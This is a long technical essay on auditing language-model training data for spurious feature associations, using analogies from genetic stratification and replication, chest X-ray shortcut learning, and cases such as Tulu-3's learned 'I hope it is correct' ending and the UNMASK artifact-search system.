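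Two teams repeated the analyses in 2019 with data on about 337,000 people of British ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Berg and colleagues found weak or no evidence of selection. So did Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, even though the genetic correlation between the two sets of height data was 0.94.

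Berg and colleagues compared the estimated effects of about 1,650 variants on height in GIANT's data and the UK Biobank's. The estimates mostly agreed, but variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive estimates in GIANT's data. This tendency accounted for only about 6% of the variance in the differences between the estimates.

Such a small bias hardly matters for a single variant, but the evidence for selection came from polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants. Random errors mostly cancel, but errors in the same direction accumulate. For example, 1,700 independent errors with a typical size of 1 add up to about 41, while 1,700 errors of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 170.

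The UK Biobank's advantage seems to have come from its more uniform sample rather than a better correction. Berg and colleagues still found little sign of selection on height among people of British ancestry when they left out the principal components. Sohail and colleagues found the same kind of bias as in GIANT when they included people of all ancestries and left out the correction. Berg and colleagues also found a faint signal in a larger European sample after a mixed-model correction, which suggests that some stratification remained.

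A study of about 17,500 pairs of siblings had seemed to confirm the evidence for selection. This was persuasive because differences between siblings should not depend on ancestry. But the research team later found that a software error had left the published estimates strongly affected by stratification. The signal disappeared after they corrected the error, which shows that a coding mistake can introduce confounding even when the study design should prevent it.

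The reanalyses did not overturn the strongest associations with height, which were similar in both datasets. Sohail and colleagues found that a weaker north–south difference remained when they used only the variants behind those associations. An auditor of text can likewise be more confident in a strong association between two features than in a score that adds up thousands of weak ones, such as an overall measure of how biased each document is. Repeating a screen within one large, uniform source also helps, because the auditor then doesn't rely entirely on a correction.

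### Missing and coarse source records

Adjusting for source works only as well as the records of where documents came from. The table shows how incomplete records affect the example with questions and software.

| Records available | False excess | T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 2,576 |
| Site A grouped with 2,000 other documents | 488 | 980 |
| 10% of site A's documents recorded as coming from elsewhere | 95 | 98 |
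| 2% of site A's documents recorded as coming from elsewhere | 19 | 4.4 |
| Complete | 0 | 0 |

Even if 10% of site A's documents were recorded wrongly, the false association would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold of about 44. If 2% were recorded wrongly, it would not pass in 10,000 documents, but T grows with the size of the dataset and would be about 435 in a million documents.

Good records of source are often unavailable. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages, and reported that builders of datasets this large typically did not document them thoroughly and that web text often lacks information about its authors. Each document in C4 is the text from one web address. The address identifies the website, but a forum can have thousands of authors. Companies that train language models often do not disclose which data they used or in what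 proportions, according to *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024).

Mansour and Heckel also tested how well a small language model could identify where a text came from. It was right 98.25% of the time for six very different sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Its accuracy was 74.8% on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections that come from the same archive of web pages and differ mainly in how they were filtered. Guessing would give 33.3%. On C4 and FineWeb alone, the model's accuracy was 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

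These collections differ across many features. For C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87% to 72% when the team removed line breaks, lists and other formatting. A simple classifier that used only word counts still reached 63%. After another language model rewrote the texts with as little formatting as possible, accuracy was 66%. Combining datasets can therefore produce false associations between many pairs of features, even when the datasets look alike to a person.

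A classifier could fill in missing source records, but it would need labelled examples from every important source, and its errors may depend on the features the auditor wants to test. Suppose a classifier assigns the 20 documents from elsewhere that have both questions and software to site A, and the 120 documents from site A that have neither to elsewhere. It classifies 98.6% of the documents correctly. But within the sources it assigns, about 89 fewer documents than expected have both features, and T is 128, so the adjustment has replaced a spurious positive association with a spurious negative one.

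Leaving the two features out of the classifier would reduce this problem, but closely related features could still cause it. It is safer to infer the source from information outside the text, such as the web address or collection date.

Mansour and Heckel also point out that a classifier cannot reliably tell which dataset a document belongs to if the datasets contain the same sources in different proportions. This matters less for an audit if the auditor adjusts for the original website instead of the dataset's name. They could also roughly estimate the proportions of sources in a model's training data by classifying text that the model generated. An auditor can use those proportions to spot a source large enough to cause confounding, but not to determine where a particular document came from.

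For text written by language models, the source is the model that generated it, which can be hard to identify later. In one of Mansour and Heckel's tests, a classifier distinguished GPT-4o's answers from those of a small Qwen model with 97.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.8% after they trained the Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. Whoever generates such data knows which model and prompt produced each answer and can easily record both.

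## When the source is itself the artifact

Geneticists adjust for ancestry because they want to know which variants affect a trait. For them, an association that comes from ancestry, like the one between the lactase variant and height, is a nuisance. But an auditor of training data often wants to know what a model could learn from the data. That can include an association that comes entirely from the mix of sources, and adjusting for source may hide it.

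### "I hope it is correct"

In one such case, Jiang and colleagues screened 10,000 of the examples that the Allen Institute for AI used to turn Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu-3. They found that maths, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language for formulas) in the prompts were linked to the sentence "I hope it is correct" in the answers.

To test whether Tulu-3 had learned this, they chose five features of prompts that might trigger the sentence and had a language model write new problems that varied them. A problem could have several numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information in a list, and it could have named characters, unnamed characters or none. Tulu-3 produced the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a character. It did so even for some coding problems, though less often for those with one part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat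 model, never produced the sentence.

The sentence "I hope it is correct" came from a formatting instruction. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes using a language model to write problems to suit a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and then solve them. For hard maths problems, the prompt told the model to end its solution with that sentence. The prompts for the persona coding data contain no such instruction. The hard maths set supplies about 150,000 of the mixture's 939,000 examples. The persona sets on grade-school maths and algebra may also contain the sentence, but the paper does not print separate prompts for them. The dataset is public, so anyone can check by counting the sentence in each part.

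This origin probably explains why characters and numbered parts matter. A problem written for a persona is likely to have a character in it, and a hard problem is likely to have several parts. The coding result is more surprising, because the persona coding problems probably have characters too, but few of their answers end with the sentence if they followed the prompts. Tulu-3 seems to have extended the pattern to coding problems, where its training data gave little support for it.

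The habit is less clearly a fault in maths. A fixed ending helps a program find the final answer, and Lambert and colleagues ask for the same sentence in one of their own evaluation prompts. The same request appears in the prompts of the maths benchmark *HARP* (2024) and of *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026). Jiang and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone intended Tulu-3 to learn the habit, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it in answers about code.

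The comparison with Meta's chat model is also weaker than it looks because the two models differ in much more than the persona data. A better comparison would be Tulu-3 trained without that data. Lambert and colleagues trained such a model but reported only its benchmark scores, which can't show whether the sentence disappeared.

Other developers have reused the persona maths sets. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) lists two of them among its instruction data, and *Nile-Chat* (2025) lists them in a data mix that also includes the algebra set. The sentence may have spread to those models too.

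### A test with nothing to compare

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 come from a persona maths set, about the same share as the hard maths set has in Tulu-3's data. All the answers in the persona set, and no others, end with the same sentence. A list appears in 80% of the persona prompts and 10% of the other prompts.

| | Examples | List in prompt | Sentence in answer | Both | Both, if independent |
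|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona maths | 1,600 | 1,280 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Elsewhere | 8,400 | 840 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 2,120 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 339 |

In the whole dataset the association is very strong, with an odds ratio of 36 and an NPMI of 0.65. But in each source either every answer has the sentence or none does, so neither source contributes anything to the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, and its statistic is 0/0. Shuffling the answers within sources doesn't help either, because the overlap is 1,280 after every shuffle, so the p-value is 1.

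An auditor who reads that p-value as "no association" would drop the pair, but the data contain no evidence either way about lists within a source. In the software and question example, by contrast, site A had pages with and without each feature, so the test could show that the two were unrelated there.

Epidemiologists call a related mistake over-adjustment. When they measure how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, they should not hold the amount of tar in people's lungs constant, because tar is part of how smoking causes cancer. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know how a dataset's construction shaped its contents should not hold the source constant, because the source is part of that construction.

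More detailed records can make over-adjustment worse. If the auditor treats every prompt template as a separate source, the test will miss any pattern that a template imposes on all its answers. With cruder records that group persona maths with other maths data, the test could compare the template's answers with others and might well flag the pair.

### Does a model learn the pooled association?

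The argument for looking at the whole dataset is that training rewards a model for predicting the pooled examples. If lists help to predict the sentence in the pool, the model will tend to learn to use them, whether the link comes from the subject, a writer's habit or the mix of sources. A source-adjusted test discards links that come from the mix of sources, so it can miss something the model learns.

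The search for artifacts differs from genetics in its purpose. Someone who only wanted to predict the height of European Americans could make some use of the lactase variant, as long as the people they applied it to had the same mix of ancestries as the original sample.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a model's input is the whole document, not just two features. In the example with site A, 57% of all documents with a question are about software, and a model given only whether a document contains a question would learn this figure. But a model that can recognize site A from its layout or style can do better by giving software a probability of 70% for the site's documents and 5% for the others, whether or not they contain a question. Its predictions would then depend on the source and not on the pooled association between questions and software.

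For a document from elsewhere that contains a question, the first model would put the chance of software at 57% and the second at 5%. Mansour and Heckel's classifiers could often tell apart even similar collections of web text, which suggests that language models can learn to recognize many sources. A model therefore need not learn every pooled association. The pooled association shows what a model could gain from a feature if it had no better clue to the source.

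Recognizing the source does not make the artifact harmless. A new prompt does not come from any source in the training data, so the artifact's effect depends on how much the prompt resembles one. Tulu-3's behaviour on coding problems fits this account. The model may have learned to recognize persona maths prompts by features such as characters and numbered parts, and then treated some coding prompts as if they were persona maths. It may instead have learned a separate link from each feature to the sentence, as Jiang and colleagues conclude. Either way, the behaviour started with a source, and a test that adjusted for source would have missed it.

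### Hospitals in chest X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging met the same problem with earlier kinds of model. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two. When images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health were pooled and ranked by likelihood of pneumonia, putting all of Mount Sinai's patients first scored 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly. In three of five comparisons, they were significantly worse at detecting pneumonia in images from outside hospitals than in new images from the hospitals they had trained on.

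Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many models on images they had quickly gathered from different places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that its models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere, so choosing similar hospitals did not prevent the problem. According to *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, some models of the period had learned to recognize children or patients lying down instead of COVID-19.

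In some of these datasets, nobody could have separated the disease from the source. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 X-rays, all from before COVID-19 emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. No period had both labels, so there would have been nothing to compare in a test within periods, as with the sentence in Tulu-3's data.

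*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that models could still use differences between sources after the images were cropped to the lungs to remove other areas that models had often relied on. One possible reason is that a hospital kept one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine left recognizable traces in every image.

Later network designs have not solved the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of dataset. The failures were caused mainly by the characteristics of the datasets.

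The same paper mentions another kind of shortcut. Models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, can rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Drains accompany the diagnosis wherever doctors use them, so this association would probably survive adjustment for hospital. A model that relies on drains may do well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients.

### Reporting both associations

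An auditor can report the association in the whole dataset next to the one within sources instead of choosing between the two analyses. In the table, "yes" means the association is larger than the minimum the auditor set in advance.

| Whole dataset | Within sources | Likely explanation | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The subject itself, or a habit common to several sources | Rewrite or add examples within sources, if the association is an artifact |
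| Yes | No | The mix of sources | Change the mix, or edit the source responsible |
| No | Yes | Differences between sources hide the association | Check each source before changing the mix |
| No | No | No sizeable association between these two features | None |

Negation and contradiction in MultiNLI belong in the first row, and chest drains and pneumothorax probably do too. Questions and software in the site A example belong in the second row.

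The case in the third row is easy to overlook because an ordinary screen doesn't detect it. Suppose two sources have 5,000 documents each. In one, 3,000 documents have lists, 1,000 have apologies and 700 have both, which is 100 more than expected if the features were independent. In the other, the numbers are 1,000, 2,000 and 500, also 100 more than expected. In the combined dataset, 4,000 documents have lists, 3,000 have apologies and 1,200 have both, exactly the number expected. The stratified test gives a T of 104, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 44. A model that recognizes the sources could learn the association, and removing one source to fix another problem would make the association visible in an ordinary screen of the remaining data.

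A "no" in the report for whether an association holds within sources must mean that the auditor checked and found no sizeable association. If one of the features doesn't vary within a source, the report should list the association there as unknown. For Tulu-3's sentence, the next step would be to read the prompt that generated the data, because the prompt explains the pattern better than any further test would.

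The explanation also affects the choice of repair. In the worked example, cutting the persona set to a tenth and replacing the removed data with data from elsewhere would reduce the share of list prompts whose answers have the sentence from 60% to about 12%. But the odds ratio would still be 36, and every remaining persona answer would still end with the sentence. A model that recognized persona maths could learn to add the sentence from those answers. Deleting the sentence from the answers would remove the association completely and keep the maths, though the developers would need another way to mark the final answer if their evaluation relies on it.

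Reporting two results per pair would double the number of tests, but for 1.89 billion pairs this raises the Bonferroni threshold for the chi-squared statistic only from about 44 to about 46, so few strong associations would be lost. One objection is that it would also double the number of findings to examine, when a screen already produces more than anyone can read.

The reading need not double either, because most pairs that appear in both analyses need to be read only once. Pairs that appear only in the whole dataset can often be grouped under the source that produced them. Maths, lists, LaTeX and characters would then form one entry for persona maths instead of dozens of separate pairs with "hope". The third row does add work, since it contains pairs that an ordinary screen would never have reported. An auditor with little time could leave those until someone plans to change the mix of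 sources.

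## What held-out replication does and does not confirm

Replication means testing an association in documents that played no part in finding it, whereas adjusting for source means reanalysing the same documents. Geneticists have relied on replication since their first genome-wide scan in 2005, which had only 96 cases and 50 controls (Huffman, 2018, *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*).

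A second positive result is a replication only if it tests the same association as the first. Candidate-gene researchers often accepted any significant variant near the original one, and with enough variants nearby, one will pass by chance. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, therefore ask for the same variant, trait and analysis, with an effect in the same direction. Before looking at the new documents, an auditor of text should likewise fix which two features to test, how to detect them and the direction of the association. If a screen links Croatian with emojis, a link between Slavic languages and exclamation marks in other documents is a new result, not a replication.

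Replication helps with exaggerated effects. It also removes most chance findings, but not all. If 1,000 unrelated pairs pass a first screen, about 50 will pass a second test at a threshold of 0.05, so the second test needs a correction too.

### Why selected effects shrink

An association that barely passes a strict threshold is usually inflated by chance, an effect geneticists call the winner's curse. Suppose the true effect is 3 standard errors. Estimates from different samples will be spread around 3, and only 0.6% will exceed 5.5, roughly the genome-wide threshold. Those that do will average 5.8, nearly twice the true effect. Estimates from new samples of the same size will average 3, because nobody selected them for being high.

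If μ is the true effect and c the threshold, the average reported effect is

μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it.

| True effect | Share of samples above 5.5 | Average effect in those samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 31% | 6.1 |
| 6 | 69% | 6.5 |
| 8 | 99% | 8.0 |

The exaggeration is large for weak effects and almost disappears for strong ones, in real data as well. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* reports results from 100 random three-way splits of UK Biobank data. Some variants' estimated effects on body mass index were up to five times larger in the splits where they reached significance than on average. For variants whose p-value fell to 10⁻¹³ or below in at least one split, the difference was under 25%.

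Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, used a fuller version of the formula in reverse, to estimate true effects from reported ones. They collected 100 papers reporting retests of 1,652 separate associations in total. If the originally reported effects had been accurate, about 1,498 would have passed at a threshold of 0.05, but only 793 did. In the 39 papers that used people of similar ancestry for the retest and gave an accurate sample size for each variant, the corrected effects predicted 458 successes out of 707, and there were 457. A match this close must be partly luck, but it suggests that exaggerated first estimates and samples too small for the true effects are enough to explain most failures in those papers.

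Jiang and colleagues' screen has the same problem because it keeps only pairs with a high NPMI. Reporting the top 100 pairs instead would not avoid it, because picking the top of a list also causes bias. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* calls this ranking bias and distinguishes it from selection bias, which comes from a threshold. An auditor who wants to know whether an association exceeds a minimum size should therefore estimate the association from new documents.

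### Discovery and retest in UNMASK

UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, includes a held-out retest in an automated search for artifacts. For MultiNLI, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A second language model checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty patterns. The system also merges patterns that are nearly the same.
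3. The system runs every pattern on all the examples, then randomly assigns 70% of them to discovery and 30% to the retest, keeping the mix of labels the same.
4. In the discovery part, it tests each pattern against each label with Fisher's exact test, which calculates exact p-values for a 2×2 table. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
5. It tests the survivors on the other 30%, where they must again be significant with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
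6. It drops patterns that are almost universal or predict the label poorly, groups those that occur together, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after checking and merging. The final ten include three kinds of word overlap linked to entailment, one length pattern linked to neutral, and six patterns of negation or absolute words linked to contradiction. The table shows five of the ten, with their retest results.

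| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one of the two sentences | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% |
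| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% |

The evidence for the common patterns is convincing, but there is little evidence for the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Its published precision and coverage imply that it occurred in only six of about 1,500 retest examples, five of them contradictions. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 86. With four contradictions instead of five, it would have failed the retest. The paper reports its p-value of 0.018 as corrected for multiple tests, but Fisher's test gives 0.018 for these counts without correction.

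The retest estimates are also subject to the winner's curse, because UNMASK uses them to score the patterns and choose which ten to keep, and a higher odds ratio gives a higher score. An unbiased estimate would need a third set of examples or one of the methods for safely reusing a holdout set.

Withholding the labels is sensible because it makes GPT-4o less likely to propose patterns that fit them by accident. But a capable model can work out most NLI labels by reading the two sentences, and GPT-4o read the retest examples along with the others. The effect is probably small with 40 examples per batch, but splitting the data before the search would have avoided it.

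GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of MultiNLI's artifacts, so UNMASK's rediscovery of negation and word overlap is weak evidence that it can find artifacts nobody has described. To test the separate question of whether a model uses these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava edit them out of the text.

### Patterns in preference data

They also ran the discovery and retest stages on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In five of its six subsets, each prompt has one good answer (chosen) and three worse ones (rejected). The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

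| Subset | Prompts | Significant patterns | Example | Linked to | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 163 | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 450 | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 183 | 4 | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.8 |
| Factuality | 475 | 3 | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 0 | None | None | None |
| Ties | 102 | 195 | Names a Harry Potter house | Chosen | 3.6 |

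None of the 95 candidate patterns for precise instruction following survived. A likely reason is how Malik and colleagues built this subset. Each prompt has a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", and a program checks whether the answer obeys it. The constraints differ, so good answers need not share a surface pattern. But the subset is small, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their patterns may be unable to express whatever signal it contains.

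Ties has the fewest prompts but the largest number of significant patterns. This may be partly because each question has many answers, which the test treats as independent. Ravuru and Srivastava dismiss the Harry Potter pattern as noise specific to one topic, but it passed their retest. The pattern probably comes from one or a few questions about Hogwarts houses. A random split of the answers puts some from the same question in both parts, so the pattern can replicate even if it depends on a single question.

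In Focus, the rejected answers come from a language model that received a slightly altered version of the prompt. If the alteration made the answers longer, it did so in both parts of the data, so the retest would confirm the link between length and rejection. Such results show only how chosen and rejected answers differ in the benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava describe them as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model at this stage.

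### What a random split leaves in both halves

A random split gives both halves the same sources, annotators and instructions in nearly the same proportions, so any association they cause will replicate. In the example with 10,000 documents, where questions and software are associated only because of site A, each half would have about 570 documents with both features, compared with 180 expected if the features were independent. The odds ratio would be about 14.7 in both halves. The prolific annotator who writes "nobody" and omits full stops would also appear in both halves.

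Duplicate documents can make a coincidence replicate. Suppose two features occur on one web page and nowhere else, and the dataset contains 20 copies of that page. A random split into two halves of 5,000 documents puts about ten copies in each. The association between the features then has a p-value of about 4×10⁻³¹ in each half, even though both results come from the same page.

In genetics, this happens when researchers unknowingly include relatives in a study, a problem called cryptic relatedness. Relatives share many variants and often a disease, so two cousins provide less evidence than two strangers. If one cousin is in the discovery group and the other in the replication group, the groups are no longer independent.

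Held-out text often contains near-copies of training examples. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), 4.6% of the validation examples in C4 and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had a near-copy in the training set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a rate of 35.2% for the test set of a collection of scanned documents. The rate was 82% for specifications, because organizations reuse templates. Another random split would not help, since the validation set had almost the same rate as the test set.

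Removing copies takes more than one pass with a standard tool. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, still contained copies after near-duplicates had been removed. In 51 of its 2,944 held-out documents, at least 90% of the five-word sequences also appeared in the training part. Some were the same newspaper issue under two library numbers, or the same book scanned by two libraries. After three rounds of checks and the removal of 180 held-out documents, none of the rest shared half or more of its sequences with the training part.

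Paraphrases can escape even this kind of check because they share few exact sequences with the original. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a dataset in which many posts were rewritten versions of others. In a random split, 50.2% of the test posts, including every one about schizophrenia, had another version in a different part of the data. The remedy was to split the original posts first, then either put each rewritten version in the same part as its original or discard it. This works only if someone has recorded which text came from which, so people who generate data with language models should keep such records.

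### Stronger ways to hold out documents

Auditors can choose among several kinds of held-out data. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Held-out data | What a successful retest rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Most coincidences, if the documents are independent | Copies, sources, annotators, shared instructions |
| Random split with copies and paraphrases kept together | Also coincidences spread by copying | Sources, annotators, shared instructions |
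| Split by source or annotator | Also habits of a single source or annotator | Instructions or processing common to all sources, similar sources on both sides |
| Separately collected corpus | Also most quirks of one collection process | Practices common to both corpora, or the subject itself |

Splitting data by annotator often changes the results. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested whether models could handle examples by new annotators in three language datasets, and found signs of annotator bias in two. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) describes ten splits of TVQA, a dataset of questions about video clips, each of which kept one annotator out of the training data. In nine of them, models gained less from biases in the questions and answers than in a split where the same annotators appeared in both the training and evaluation data.

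A split by source can still miss a confounder if similar sources are on both sides. If site A is in the discovery part and the other sources are held out, the link between questions and software disappears in the retest. But the link would return if the held-out part contained another question-and-answer site about software. A stratified test handles this case better.

An auditor should not discard every pattern that fails to replicate when the data is split by source. If all of Tulu-3's persona maths data were in the discovery part, the link between maths prompts and "I hope it is correct" would fail the retest, even though the model had learned to use the phrase.

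Separately collected data give the strongest test, but the results depend on how consistently outcomes are measured. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, retested 6,289 variants from earlier scans. Variants linked to measurements such as blood pressure reached genome-wide significance again 94.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for variants linked to diseases such as asthma and eczema. They suggest that inconsistent diagnoses and records, and too little data to detect small effects, explain part of the gap.

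### When an association fails in a new corpus

In genetics, failure to replicate in a large enough follow-up study usually counts against the original finding, as Kraft and colleagues explain. A variant's effect on a disease should hold for other people, at least those of similar ancestry. An artifact need not appear in other datasets, because it comes from how one dataset was made. For example, SNLI's link between "a cat" and contradiction would probably be much weaker in a corpus without captions about dogs, but that would not mean the link in SNLI arose by chance.

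A successful replication is ambiguous too, because datasets built in similar ways can share an artifact. Negation is associated with contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, whose workers received similar instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava criticize an earlier method that compares datasets to find artifacts, because it assumes that at least one dataset lacks the pattern. This is rarely true when the datasets' creators used the same procedure.

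The best order is therefore to retest first in new documents from the same process, then in a corpus that other people made differently. The textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* similarly recommends starting with an independent sample from the original population. An association that fails the first retest may be a coincidence or too weak to detect. One that passes the first but fails the second is a good candidate for an artifact, although the two corpora may also differ in subject. One that passes both could reflect the subject itself or a practice common to both corpora, and the auditor has to find out how each corpus was made to tell which.

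Changing the corpus can also change what a feature measures. Palmer and Pe'er found that when researchers retested variants in people of a different ancestry, the strongest associations replicated less often than predicted. This is probably because a variant may be inherited together with the true cause in one population but not in another. Similarly, a latent that responds to Croatian in one corpus might respond mostly to Serbian in another.

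### What splitting costs

Holding out documents leaves fewer for the search, which makes it more likely to miss a real association. Suppose an auditor tests a million pairs with a threshold of 5.5 standard errors, and one association would average 7 standard errors in the whole dataset. Searching the whole dataset would detect it 93% of the time. In half the data, the association would average only 4.9 standard errors and pass the same threshold 29% of the time, and it would still have to pass the retest.

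A more lenient first stage recovers much of the loss. If the auditor sends every pair with a p-value below 0.001 to the second half, about 1,000 unrelated pairs get through, so the second half needs a correction for only about that many tests. The association then passes both stages 77% of the time, still less than 93%. Kraft and colleagues make the same point about genetics, where studies used two stages mainly to save money by reading only the most promising variants in the second group.

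Splitting the documents saves nothing if an auditor has already recorded every feature in every document. For a fixed list of pairs, testing all the documents with a correction for the number of pairs has more statistical power than splitting and still controls chance findings. Splitting is useful when a language model or a person invents the hypotheses after reading the documents, or when the retest uses expensive human annotation.

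Splitting the data reduces statistical power most for rare features. Two features that occur only in the same three of 10,000 documents can pass a screen of 1.89 billion pairs on the full dataset, but not after the auditor splits it in half. Even if all three documents are in the discovery half, the p-value there is about 5×10⁻¹¹, above the Bonferroni threshold of 2.6×10⁻¹¹, and the pair can't be retested because neither feature occurs in the held-out half.

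Another option is to combine the data from both stages in the final test, with a threshold that accounts for the selection in the first stage. Pan, Li and colleagues (2011) note that this is often more efficient than analysing the stages separately, in *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies*. But Palmer and Pe’er point out that a combined estimate still contains the exaggerated result from the first stage. An auditor can use the combined data to decide whether an association exists, and only the held-out documents to estimate how strong it is.

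## Artifacts that a pairwise screen misses

A screen that finds nothing is evidence of clean data only if it would probably have found an artifact. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset contains a certain kind of artifact. If the screen detects that kind 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to 9%. If it does so only 1% of the time, the probability falls only to 49.7%.

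### Power for uncommon features

A test's power to detect a real association depends on the strength of the association, the number of documents, how common the features are and the significance threshold. Suppose two features each occur in 100 of 10,000 documents. If they were independent, they would share one document on average. With Fisher's exact test, they must share at least 13 documents to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1.89 billion pairs, but only six to get a p-value below 0.001.

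| Documents shared on average | Odds ratio | Power at 2.6×10⁻¹¹ | Power at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.1% | 38% |
| 6.6 | 7.4 | 1% | 66% |
| 10 | 12 | 19% | 95% |
| 20 | 31 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows a moderate association, in which the features co-occur five times as often as chance predicts. The strict threshold would miss it 999 times in 1,000. The second row has the same odds ratio as the association between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI. That association is easy to detect only because both features are common and the dataset has over 200,000 examples.

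The lenient threshold could let through up to 1.9 million chance pairs, so it is useful only if the auditor can retest the passing pairs in new documents. Collecting more data helps more. With 100,000 documents and the same proportions, the first row's power at the strict threshold rises from 0.1% to about 98%.

More data does not help a screen with a fixed NPMI cut-off. To reach the 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues required for real data, these two features would have to share 32 of their 100 documents, an odds ratio of about 68. All four associations in the table typically score below 0.5, however large the dataset.

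### Two features that determine a third

Some artifacts don't show up in any pair of features. For example, the answers in a dataset might contain an apology when the prompt has either a list or a question, but not when it has both or neither.

| List in prompt | Question in prompt | Apology in answer | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 2,500 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,500 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,500 |
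| Yes | Yes | No | 2,500 |

Half of the answers contain an apology whether or not the prompt has a list, and whether or not it has a question. Lists and questions are also independent of each other. All three pairs therefore have an NPMI of exactly 0, although the two prompt features together determine whether the answer contains an apology. This pattern is known as exclusive or (XOR). *Interaction models matter* explains that geneticists use it to model variants that have little or no effect alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four training texts, from "very good" to "not good", also follow it.

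The pattern is completely hidden only if each feature occurs in half of the documents. If lists and questions each occurred in 1% of prompts, 99% of answers to list prompts would have an apology, compared with 1% of answers to other prompts, and any screen would detect the difference.

A more likely problem is a combination that raises the rate of something already fairly common. Suppose 10% of answers contain an apology, but half do if the prompt has a list and asks about the law. If each prompt feature occurs independently in 5% of 10,000 documents, only 25 documents have both. About 60 of the 500 prompts with lists get an apology, compared with about 50 expected, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.08. Testing only the 25 documents with both features would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, because about 12 have an apology and only 2.5 would be expected to.

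### Searching 39 trillion triples

With 61,521 latents, there are about 39 trillion triples, roughly 20,500 times the number of pairs. If scoring every pair took an hour, scoring every triple at the same speed would take more than two years. The Bonferroni threshold also falls to 1.3×10⁻¹⁵, which the example with lists and law would not come close to passing.

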